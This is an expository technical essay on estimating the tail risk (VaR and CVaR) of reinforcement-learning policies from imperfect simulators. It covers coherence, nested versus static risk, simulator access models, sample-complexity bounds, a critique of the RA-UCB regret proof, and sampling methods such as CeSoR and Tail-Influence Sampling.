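# Estimating the tail risk of a policy from an imperfect simulator

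## Tail risk, policies and simulators

Tail risk is the risk of the rare worst outcomes of an uncertain process, such as a crash that ends one trip in a hundred. It matters for any agent that acts repeatedly and must avoid certain failures. Measuring it directly requires letting those failures happen often enough to count, so engineers usually run the agent in a simulator and estimate the risk from the simulated runs. But the simulator differs from the world, and a difference too small to notice in the average can be very large in the tail.

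The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law that gives the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards from a start state onward. Many versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. Because the transitions are random, returns vary from run to run, so a policy has a distribution of returns, written $Z$ below. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn policies by trial and error, usually aims for the policy with the highest mean return.

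The mean is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. The worst case is no better a guide, since a car that must avoid every conceivable crash cannot drive at all. Keeping the mean but attaching a huge penalty to crashes makes the assessment depend heavily on the size of the penalty, and a badly chosen penalty can make the robot behave irrationally. Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead describe the bad tail of the distribution, and CVaR always lies between the mean and the worst case.

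### VaR and CVaR on a delivery robot

For example, a delivery robot might get a return of 100 if it arrives and 0 if it crashes. It might crash in 1% of real runs and 0.2% of simulated runs.

Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the boundary of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of runs:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z\le z)\ge \alpha\}$$

At $\alpha$ = 5% the robot's VaR is 100, both in reality and in the simulator, because fewer than 5% of runs crash. It would still be 100 if a crash returned minus a million, because VaR marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure the returns within it.

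Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which some authors call expected shortfall, is the average over the worst $\alpha$ fraction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_t(Z)\,dt$$

The worst 5% of real runs consist of the 1% that crash and another 4% that arrive safely, so their average reward, which is the CVaR at $\alpha$ = 5%, is (1 × 0 + 4 × 100)/5 = 80. In the simulator only 0.2% of all runs crash, so the same average is 96. Since these are rewards, a higher CVaR is better. At $\alpha$ = 100% CVaR is the mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

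| | Real | Simulated | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 99 | 99.8 | 0.8 |
| VaR at 5% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 80 | 96 | 16 |
| CVaR at 1% | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Every row results from the same 0.8-percentage-point error in the crash rate. As long as the crash probability $p$ is at most $\alpha$, this robot's CVaR is $100(1-p/\alpha)$, so any error in $p$ is divided by $\alpha$. An engineer who compared only the means would think the simulator was very accurate.

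There is a trap in the definition. Textbooks often describe CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below VaR, which is right for continuous distributions and wrong for lumpy ones. For the robot at 5%, "at or below 100" takes in every run and gives 99. "Strictly below 100" takes in only the crashes and gives 0. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, sort this out by counting only as many of the runs at the boundary as it takes to fill up the $\alpha$ fraction, and that gives 80. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, developed for such cases gives the same number:

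$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_s\Big\{s-\frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(s-Z)^+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $(s-Z)^+$ is the shortfall of the return below $s$, or zero if there is none, and the maximum is reached at $s$ = VaR. The lumpy case matters because any finite list of simulated returns has a lumpy distribution.

VaR has another problem when the distribution of $Z$ has lumps. At exactly $\alpha$ = 1%, the robot's real VaR is 0 by the definition above, but 100 if the definition requires $P(Z\le z)$ to be strictly greater than $\alpha$, and both conventions are in use. Acerbi and Tasche point out that in such a case the sample VaR does not converge, however many runs one collects, but the average of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of the sample does.

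### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and named measures that have them coherent. For rewards, with $\rho(Z)$ as the value that the measure assigns to a random return, they read:

- Monotonicity: if $Z$ is at most $Z'$ in every possible outcome, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$.
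- Translation invariance: a guaranteed extra reward of $c$ raises the value by exactly $c$.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every reward doubles the value.
- Superadditivity: $\rho(Z+Z')\ge\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$. Two robots together are worth at least the sum of their separate values, because one may do well when the other fails. (With costs in place of rewards the inequality turns round and the name becomes subadditivity.)

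Mean minus variance, a popular criterion, fails the first condition because it can give a lower value to an option that is never worse. A return that is always 0 has value 0, but a fair coin flip between 0 and 100 has value 50 − 2,500 = −2,450.

VaR fails the last property, superadditivity. Two of the delivery robots, crashing independently, show this at $\alpha$ = 1.5%. Each alone has a VaR of 100, the same as if it never crashed, because it crashes in only 1% of runs. The chance that at least one of them crashes is 1.99%, which exceeds 1.5%, so the VaR of the combined return is also 100, but superadditivity requires at least 200. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* contains a similar example with bonds. CVaR at the same level is 33 for each robot and 99 for the pair, and Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR satisfies all four properties for any distribution. In 2014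 the Basel Committee, which writes guidelines for bank supervision, replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk.

None of this protects anyone from a bad simulator. The 96 in the table comes from a coherent measure.

### Static and nested risk

The CVaR figures above measure static risk, meaning that they apply CVaR once, to the return of the whole run. This causes difficulty when the agent can revise its plan partway through. Gagne and Dayan (2021) give an example in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*. The agent starts in state A and goes right. Nine times in ten, the run then ends with a reward of 2. One time in ten, the agent lands in state B and chooses again. Going right gives 0 for certain, and going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

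With $\alpha$ at 10%, the worst tenth of runs from A are exactly those that reach B. If the plan is to go right at B, their average is 0. If the plan is to go left, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so left is the better plan. But if the agent reaches B and recomputes the 10% CVaR there, the worst tenth of outcomes from going left average −2, while going right still gives 0, so the agent drops its plan. The plan is therefore not time consistent. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage and given the history so far, the rest of it is still optimal.

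One repair is to commit at the start. The agent then has to adjust $\alpha$ as it goes, and at B the right level is 100%, because the runs through B already make up the whole of the worst tenth. The other repair is nested risk, which applies the measure again at every step to the value of what follows:

$$r_1+\rho\big(r_2+\rho(r_3+\dots)\big)$$

In the example, left at B is worth −2, and a 10% chance of −2 makes the plan worth −2 at A. Right is worth 0 at both points, so an agent that maximises nested CVaR chooses right from the beginning and has no reason to change its plan later. Lam, Verma and colleagues (2023) adopt the nested form in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures and Non-Linear Function Approximation* for this reason and because it simplifies computation. Under nested CVaR, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, whereas the best policy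 for static CVaR may also need to depend on the history of the run.

However, nested CVaR is a strange number to report, because two policies with identical returns can get different nested values. Petrik (2023) lists this among its drawbacks in *Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides. Suppose the delivery robot's 1% chance of crashing arises in two stages: it enters a busy street in 10% of real runs, and it crashes in 10% of those. The distribution of returns is unchanged, so static CVaR at 5% is still 80. But the chance of a crash in the busy street exceeds 5%, so the nested value there is 0. The chance of entering the street also exceeds 5%, so the nested value of the whole run is 0 too. If a single random event had decided the crash, the nested value would have been 80. Gagne and Dayan also show an agent with nested CVaR accepting a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing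 5.

Static CVaR is the right measure for someone who wants to know how bad the worst deliveries are. The nested version is used mainly because it makes step-by-step planning and proofs work. The two measures also have different simulator requirements.

### Kinds of simulator

With the most basic kind of simulator access, one submits a policy and gets back a whole run from the start state. This is enough to estimate the static CVaR of a fixed policy by collecting the returns from many runs, sorting them, and averaging the worst 5%.

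Estimating nested risk requires several sampled next states from the same state and action, and whole runs through a large state space may never visit the same state twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use a single sample because it gives an unbiased estimate of a mean. But a CVaR estimate from a single return is just that return, so for the delivery robot it would average 99 instead of 80.

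Theorists often assume a generative model, which accepts any state and action and returns a sampled next state. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it also returns the reward. The same paper describes a weaker form of access, the local simulator, which can restart only from states that earlier runs have reached. A local simulator is much easier to provide. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) suggests saving checkpoints of the simulator, and notes that in large problems the agent may not even know which states exist, let alone be able to start from them.

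The kinds of queries a simulator allows are separate from its accuracy, but the two are easy to confuse in the theoretical literature. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a simulator as something that draws next states from the "ground-truth" transition law. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "generative model" and "simulator" for a way to query the environment itself. Roboticists use the word for a physics program with guessed friction coefficients, which can be inaccurate.

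The phrase "weak simulator" can cause the same confusion. It comes from Lam and colleagues, whose weak simulator returns sampled next states for any state and action but no rewards. It is weak only because it omits the rewards. The samples follow the true transition law exactly, and the paper's guarantee for its learning algorithm depends on that. Lam and colleagues call this assumption mild and give the example of a game player who can anticipate the opponent's next moves. This seems too generous, because a player can know which moves are possible without being able to sample them at the right frequencies, and the difficulty in estimating tail risk is getting those frequencies right. The delivery robot's simulator fails the assumption because it produces crashes only a fifth as often as they happen in reality.

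### Three sources of error

The first source of error in the robot's estimated CVaR is too few samples. Even 100 perfectly faithful runs have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no crash, and the estimated CVaR is then 100 at every level. This random error shrinks as the number of runs grows.

A wrong transition law is different because more simulation does not correct it. A million runs in the robot's simulator only make the estimate of 96 more precise. Petrik separates the two kinds of uncertainty with a farming example, in which the weather is random and the pests' response to a pesticide is merely unknown. For the robot, chance determines whether tomorrow's run ends in a crash, while not knowing whether the crash rate is 1% or 0.2% is uncertainty about the model.

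In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as the value of some metric in simulation minus its value in reality, and trace it to mismatches in observations, actions, transitions or rewards. A noisy camera or a slow motor can change how often the robot crashes, just as wrong friction can. A wrong reward doesn't change how often the robot crashes, but it assigns the wrong value to each crash. Under this definition, the gap depends on both the metric and the policy. If the robot never crashed in another simulator and every run returned 99, that simulator's gap would be zero in the mean and 19 in CVaR at 5%.

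The dependence on the policy leads to the third error, in which a policy is tuned to the simulator's faults. Suppose the robot could also cut across a car park, where it crashes in 3% of real runs but never in simulation, because nobody modelled the reversing cars. The simulated CVaR at 5% is 100 for the car park and 96 for the old route, so an optimiser that relies on the simulator chooses the car park. The real values are 40 for the car park and 80 for the old route. The simulator is therefore off by 16 on the route someone had checked and by 60 on the route the optimiser chose because of that error. Planning methods that treat a learned model as accurate are open to this problem, and Chen and colleagues describe the usual model-based approach in those terms. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warns that even small errors in a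 model can lead to significant errors in the solution. Comparing the simulator with reality under one policy therefore gives only weak evidence about the next policy, especially if an optimiser produced that policy in the same simulator.

### Importance weighting

If one knows how the simulator's probabilities differ from the real ones, there is a simple correction. The importance weight of an outcome is its real probability divided by its simulated probability. A simulated crash gets weight 0.01/0.002 = 5 and a safe run gets 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992. Of 10,000 simulated runs about 20 crash. Count each of them five times and they stand for 100 crashes, which is the real 1%. In the maximisation formula for CVaR, each simulated shortfall enters multiplied by its weight, and at $s$ = 100 and $\alpha$ = 5% the result is

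$$100-\frac{1}{0.05}\times 0.002\times 5\times 100 = 80$$

The weight of 5 uses the real crash rate, and anyone who knows that rate doesn't need the simulator. The method becomes useful when the ratio can be estimated from an event that precedes the crash, such as entering the busy street. Suppose the simulator sends the robot there in 2% of runs, while the real robot goes there in 10%, but the simulator is right that the robot has a one-in-ten chance of crashing there. Counting how often the real robot enters the street is then enough to give every busy-street run its weight of 5, without observing any real crashes. The estimate still depends on the rest of the simulator being correct.

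Weighting also doesn't change how few crashes the simulator produces. On average, 1,000 simulated runs contain two crashes. With one crash, the corrected CVaR at 5% is about 90, and with three it is about 70. With probability 13.5% there are none, and the estimate is 100. Deliberately making the simulator more dangerous than reality helps. If the robot enters the busy street in half of all simulated runs, 1,000 runs contain about 50 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.2, so they add up to the same 1% with far less noise.

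If the simulator never crashes, the correction fails because the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0 and there are no simulated crashes to weight. Every run returns 100, so the estimated CVaR is 100 at every level, however many runs there are. A simulator that crashes once in a million runs is hardly better in practice, since most batches would contain no crashes and each crash that did occur would carry a weight of 10,000. Information about the missing crashes then has to come from real runs or from an assumption about how much probability the simulator may have left out.

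## Proofs for an exact simulator: how many samples a tail estimate needs

Suppose the delivery robot's simulator were exact and the robot crashed in 0.2% of runs. The only error left would be random sampling error, which is large for tail estimates. The CVaR at 5% from 1,000 runs is the average of the worst 50, and the other 950 are used only to find where the tail begins. On average, two of those 50 are crashes, but 13.5% of 1,000-run batches contain no crashes and give an estimate of 100 instead of the true 96. Even with 1,500 runs, there is a 5% chance of seeing no crash.

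The standard error from 1,000 runs is 0.14 for the mean return, 2.8 for the CVaR at 5% and 14 for the CVaR at 1%. If none of the runs crashes, we can rule out a crash rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a robot with that rate would crash at least once in 95% of batches of this size. We can therefore conclude only that the CVaR is at least 94 at the 5% level and at least 70 at the 1% level, which doesn't justify reporting 100.

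The same reasoning gives a rule for any policy whose returns lie in a range of width $B$. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs fall below VaR, and none falls short by more than $B$, so the average shortfall over $m$ runs has a variance of at most $\alpha B^2/m$. CVaR divides the shortfall by $\alpha$, so in large samples its standard error is at most

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{\alpha m}}$$

In the worst case, then, the CVaR at 5% from 1,000 runs is about as uncertain as a mean from 50 runs.

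### The plug-in estimate and its bias

The usual estimator, called the plug-in estimator, puts the sampled returns $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ into the maximisation formula for CVaR in place of the unknown distribution:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\max_s\Big\{s-\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^m (s-Z_i)^+\Big\}$$

This equals the average of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of the sample, and it is too optimistic on average. For a cutoff $s$ fixed in advance, the expression in braces is an unbiased estimate of its true counterpart. But the maximum chooses $s$ after seeing the sample, so in every sample the result is at least as high as it would be at the true VaR. Taking the average over samples gives

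$$E\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big]\ \ge\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-\frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-Z)^+\big]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality, because a maximum of linear functions is convex. The average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average.

The bias depends on where the tail boundary falls. If the robot crashes in 1% of runs, its true CVaR at 1% is 0. In a batch of 100, the worst 1% is a single run, and with probability 37% that run is a safe delivery, so the estimate averages 37. It averages 12 with 1,000 runs and 4 with 10,000. At the 5% level, the same robot's bias is negligible with 100 runs, because only batches with more than five crashes, which are rare, bias the estimate. The bad case is a jump in the returns exactly at $\alpha$, where the sample VaR also fails to converge.

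A concentration bound limits how often the estimate can be far off in either direction. Lam and colleagues use one by Yu, Haskell and Xu (2018). For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with $\alpha$ as the tail fraction, it reads:

$$P\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\Big(1+\frac{4}{\varepsilon\alpha}\Big)\exp\Big(-\frac{m\,\varepsilon^2\alpha^2}{2(1+\alpha)^2}\Big)$$

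The bound holds for every distribution in the range and every sample size, but it is very loose. For the robot with the 1% crash rate, estimating the CVaR at 5% to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes 3.9 million runs according to the bound, compared with about 6,000 according to a normal approximation. Much of the difference comes from the $\alpha^2$ in the bound's exponent, where the variance calculation has only $\alpha$.

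### RA-UCB

An agent that learns a risk-averse policy needs a tail estimate at every step of its planning. Ordinary reinforcement learning plans with the Bellman update, which sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. A nested-risk agent replaces the expectation with a risk measure $\rho$:

$$Q_h(x,a)=r_h(x,a)+\rho\big(V_{h+1}(x')\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the random next state, $V_{h+1}$ is the value from step $h+1$ onward, and $Q_h$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $x$ at step $h$. As with a single return, the CVaR estimate from one sampled next state is that state's value, and fitting a function to many such targets gives their mean. An agent that used one sample per update would therefore learn the risk-neutral policy, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Lam and colleagues get the extra samples from their weak simulator.

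Their algorithm, Risk-Aware Upper Confidence Bound (RA-UCB), plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step to the first:

1. For every state and action that it took at step $h$ in an earlier episode, it draws $m$ next states from the simulator.
2. It looks up the current estimate of $V_{h+1}$ at those $m$ states, computes the plug-in risk, and adds the reward it observed at the time. The result is a target value for that state and action.
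3. It fits a smooth function $\mu$ to the targets by kernel ridge regression, which predicts the value of an unvisited pair from similar visited pairs. The kernel $k$ is the measure of similarity.
4. It adds a bonus $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is large for pairs unlike any it has visited, and caps the sum at the largest return still possible.

It then plays the episode, always taking the action with the highest resulting value. The bonus raises the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, so the agent tries them and learns their rewards, which it can observe only in real episodes.

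Lam and colleagues measure performance by regret, the sum over episodes of the gap between the best possible nested value and the nested value of the policy the agent used. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-1/(T^2H^2)$,

$$R_T\le 5B_TH\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_k(T,\lambda)}+2TH\cdot\Xi\big(m,(8T^3H^3)^{-1}\big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\Gamma_k(T,\lambda)$, the maximum information gain, measures how much $T$ observations can reveal about a function of the assumed smoothness. It acts as an effective number of dimensions. The regression's smoothing parameter $\lambda$ is set to $1+1/T$.
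- $B_T$ is the weight $\beta$ on the exploration bonus. It is of order $H$ times the sum of $\sqrt{\Gamma_k}$ and $\sqrt{\log N_\infty}$, where $N_\infty$ counts how many functions it takes to approximate every value function the algorithm might produce.
- $\Xi(m,\delta)$ is the error that the risk estimate from $m$ samples exceeds with probability at most $\delta$.

The theorem also assumes that the regression can represent the true values exactly. For the common squared exponential kernel, the first term of the bound grows like $\sqrt{T}$ times powers of $\log T$, so its contribution to the average regret per episode goes to zero. The term with $\Xi$ is proportional to $T$, so its contribution goes to zero only if the risk estimates keep getting better, which they can't with a biased simulator.

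Lam and colleagues tried the algorithm on two problems. In the first, a robot crosses a slippery room to a goal worth 10, losing reward exponentially as it nears obstacles whose positions it doesn't know. Episodes last 30 steps, and each risk estimate uses $m$ = 100 next states. Over 50 episodes with the learned policy, the lowest total reward was at least 3.0 at $\alpha$ = 10%, but close to 0 at 50% and 90%. The cautious policy, learned at 10%, had a lower average. The worst 10% of 50 episodes is five episodes, and the experiment compared settings of $\alpha$ without testing a rival algorithm.

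The other problem is a simplified currency market built from the euro-dollar exchange rates of 2017. Each hour, the agent can buy or sell a fixed volume. Over 100 episodes, $\alpha$ = 10% again gave a higher worst final wealth and a lower average than the other two settings. The algorithm again used 100 next states per estimate, but a price history contains only one next state for each hour. Drawing the other 99 is the main difficulty in a real market, and Lam and colleagues do not explain how they did it.

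### Checking the proof

Lam and colleagues estimate risk with the plug-in maximum, which is biased upwards for any finite $m$, although they say that the weak simulator lets them build an unbiased estimate. The bias affects the proof because the regression step uses a result that treats the errors in the targets as noise with mean zero. The proof can be repaired. A bias of at most $b$ in each target adds at most $b\sqrt{t}$ to the error bound after $t$ episodes, and this extra term stays bounded if $m$ grows in proportion to $T$.

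But the paper's sample count doesn't allow for such growth. Its Corollary 1 states that for CVaR about $TH$ samples, times a logarithm, are enough in total to keep the $\Xi$ term as small as the rest of the bound. That would mean an $m$ that grows only logarithmically with $T$. It can't be right, because $\Xi$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$. To turn a term proportional to $T\cdot\Xi$ into one of order $\sqrt{T}$, $m$ has to be of order $T$. The mistake is in Appendix D.5. Solving the concentration bound for $m$ gives

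$$m=\frac{2(1+\alpha)^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2\alpha^2}\,\log\Big(\frac{2}{\delta}\Big(1+\frac{4}{\varepsilon\alpha}\Big)\Big)$$

and the appendix moves the fraction in front inside the logarithm. The proof needs $\varepsilon^2$ to be of order $B_T^2\,\Gamma_k/T$, so the fraction grows almost in proportion to $T$. Ten times as many episodes then take roughly a hundred times as many simulator samples in total, where the corollary promises little more than ten. This assumes that the algorithm stores its samples. As written, it draws new ones for every past pair in every episode, which multiplies the total by about $T/2$ again.

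The proof in Appendix D.4 has a more serious problem. It applies $\Xi$, which bounds the error of an estimate from $m$ samples, to the value of the single next state the agent happened to reach. One random outcome can be far from the risk. For example, the delivery robot's return is 0 or 100 while its CVaR at 1% is 80, and taking more simulator samples does not reduce the difference.

I don't think a better argument could save the theorem as stated, because there is a simple counterexample.

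An agent starts at the head of a chain of $k$ states. At each state it moves on with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise the episode ends safely with a reward of 1. At the end of the chain it chooses between two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, without knowing which is which. Moving on is the worst $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes at every step, so the nested CVaR at the start equals the value of the button the policy would press. A policy that would press the wrong button has a regret of 1 in every episode, even if the episode ends before it reaches the buttons. The weak simulator returns no rewards, so the agent has to reach the buttons to learn which one is worth 1. With $\alpha$ = 5% and five steps, it reaches them once in 3.2 million episodes. Until then any algorithm can only guess, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The waiting time grows like $(1/\alpha)^k$, but the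 regret bound has no term that grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the bound is false for a long enough chain.

A lower bound by Du, Wang and Huang (2022) also supports this. It applies to agents that learn nested CVaR from ordinary episodes, and it grows exponentially with the horizon. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) lists the bound. RA-UCB may still be a sensible algorithm, but a correct guarantee for it would need a similar exponential factor.

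### Sample complexity with a generative model

The exponential factor disappears if the agent can query any state and action directly, because it no longer has to reach the bad states by chance. The sample complexity in this setting is the number of samples needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The bounds below apply to problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter to the value.

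Deng and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm that draws the same number of next states for every state and action, uses their frequencies as the transition law, and plans in the resulting model with nested CVaR. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$ and their lower bound as $1/\alpha$, so nobody knows the right power for small tails. At $\alpha$ = 5% and $\gamma$ = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithms, the hardest problems need between 1,900 and 40,000 times as many samples as they would for the mean. For static CVaR, they cite a lower bound with a single extra factor of $1/\alpha$.

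Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, claim to raise the lower bound for nested CVaR to $1/\alpha^2$, with a weaker dependence on the horizon. The claim needs checking, because the construction in their proof gives only $1/\alpha$. It uses a state that leads to a reward of 0 forever with probability $p$, and otherwise to a reward of 1 forever. For $p\le\alpha$ the CVaR of what follows is $(1-p/\alpha)/(1-\gamma)$, so a difference of $\varepsilon$ in value corresponds to a difference of $\varepsilon\alpha(1-\gamma)$ in $p$. Detecting that difference takes about $p/(\varepsilon\alpha(1-\gamma))^2$ samples, which is at most of order $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$. The lower bound of Deng and colleagues is therefore safer to rely on.

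Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. Each one comes from a utility function $u$:

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(Z)=\max_\eta\big\{\eta+E[u(Z-\eta)]\big\}$$

Setting $u(t)=\min(t,0)/\alpha$ gives CVaR. Mortensen and Talebi's general upper bound depends on risk aversion through the square of $u(-1/(1-\gamma))$, the utility of the largest possible shortfall. For CVaR this gives $1/\alpha^2$ again, but with a horizon factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ instead of the $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ in the specialised analysis.

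If $u$ is minus infinity for some shortfalls, no finite number of samples is enough for every problem. The worst case is one such measure. A disaster with a probability of one in a billion changes it completely, but no sample of reasonable size can distinguish that disaster from an impossible one. Deng and colleagues still get a finite bound for the worst case by assuming that every possible next state has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, a value that is usually unknown for disasters. Under this assumption, the algorithm only has to sample each possible next state once, which takes about $1/p_{\min}$ samples per state and action, whatever the accuracy or horizon.

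Entropic risk, $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log E[e^{-\beta Z}]$, has a parameter $\beta$ instead of a tail fraction, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. In *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2026), Mortensen and Talebi prove upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed for its nested form, and both grow exponentially with $\beta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential factor is about 22,000 in the lower bound and 490 million in the upper bound.

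| Nested objective | Samples that suffice | Samples that some problem needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | the same |
| CVaR | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{(1-\gamma\alpha)SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\alpha\varepsilon^2}$ |
| CVaR with $\alpha\ge\gamma$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | the same |
| Worst case, $\alpha\le p_{\min}$ | $\frac{SA}{p_{\min}}$ | the same |
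| Entropic risk | $\frac{SA\,e^{2\beta/(1-\gamma)}}{(1-\gamma)^2\beta^2\varepsilon^2}\min\{S,\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\}$ | $\frac{SA\,e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}}{\beta^2\varepsilon^2}$ |

The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. All of these bounds are for the hardest problem of a given size and assume that the samples follow the true transition law.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Problems with too many states to query one by one call for a different approach. A policy gradient method describes the policy by adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and changes them in whatever direction improves the objective. For static CVaR the direction follows from the maximisation formula. At the best cutoff $q$, which is VaR, a small change in the cutoff has no first-order effect, so only the change in the probabilities of the runs matters:

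$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=-\frac{1}{\alpha}E\Big[(q-Z)^+\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action it took at step $t$. For each run that ends below $q$, the update makes the actions in that run less likely, in proportion to the shortfall. Runs above $q$ contribute nothing. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) developed a sampling version that estimates $q$ from a batch of runs and averages over the runs below that estimate. At $\alpha$ = 5%, a batch of 400 runs therefore provides at most 20 runs to average over.

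Sometimes no run contributes to the gradient. Early in training, for example, the delivery robot might crash in 30% of runs. Its VaR at 5% is then 0, and every run in the tail returns exactly 0, so every shortfall is zero and the gradient vanishes. This happens even though the other 70% of runs contain information about how to arrive safely.

Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) address both problems in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* with an algorithm called CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk). The soft-risk part starts training with the whole batch, as if $\alpha$ were 100%, and gradually lowers $\alpha$ to its target, so the robot can learn from its successful runs before it concentrates on its failures.

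The cross-entropy part changes which runs the simulator produces. It applies where the simulator draws some conditions of each run, such as the weather or the traffic, from a known distribution. After each batch, the sampler shifts this distribution towards the conditions of the worst runs, so the next batch contains more of them. Importance weights correct for the shift, as they did when the simulator oversampled the robot's busy street. If a random road closure sends the robot to the busy street in 2% of runs and the sampler raises this to 50%, the standard error of the CVaR at 5% from 1,000 runs drops from 2.8 to about 0.55. Without the shift, reaching that standard error would take about 26,000 runs. Rare-event tests of automated vehicles use the same principle.

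Greenberg and colleagues reported better tail returns than standard CVaR policy gradients in maze navigation, driving and resource allocation, including tasks where the standard method failed completely. But the sampler can only shift conditions that the simulator exposes. It can't adjust other causes of crashes, such as noise inside the physics engine.

### Tail-Influence Sampling

When the policy is fixed and only its risk needs estimating, a simulator that can start from any state and action offers another way to save samples. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines which states and actions an evaluator should query to estimate static CVaR most accurately. Querying all of them equally wastes samples on those that hardly affect the tail. Querying the most visited ones can also waste samples, because a common state may have predictable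 outcomes while a rare one determines how bad the worst runs are.

Their method, Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS), first spends part of the budget on a pilot that queries every state-action pair equally. From the pilot it builds a rough model and computes the distribution of returns, working backwards from the end of the run. It then calculates how much each pilot sample would move the final CVaR estimate, adding up the effects if the same pair occurs at several steps. The standard deviation of these effects is the pair's influence, $\sigma_g$ for pair $g$. If the pair receives a share $w_g$ of $N$ queries, the mean squared error of the estimate is approximately

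$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g\frac{\sigma_g^2}{w_g}$$

Shares proportional to $\sigma_g$ minimize this error, a rule Neyman introduced for surveys in 1934. With two pairs whose influences are 1 and 3, an equal split gives an error of $20/N$, and the optimal split of one to three gives $16/N$. The gain can be much larger. Bourigault and colleagues construct a problem in which ten pairs are visited equally often and have the same mean and variance of reward, but only one can affect the tail. The best allocation there has a tenth of the error of an equal split.

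TIS spends the rest of the budget by these shares, keeping a small part for equal sampling, and uses only the new samples for the final estimate. Bourigault and colleagues prove that as the budget grows, the error approaches that of an evaluator who knew the influences from the start, even when the pilot's samples count toward the budget. The proof requires a fixed, finite set of states and returns, and a tail boundary that doesn't coincide with a jump in the distribution. The robot with a 1% crash rate meets the second condition at $\alpha$ = 5% but not at 1%. There is no guarantee for a finite budget, and if the pilot misses a rare disaster, TIS will assign too few queries to the pair that causes it. An "anchored" version guards against this by averaging the influence shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. In the limit, its error is at most twice the optimum.

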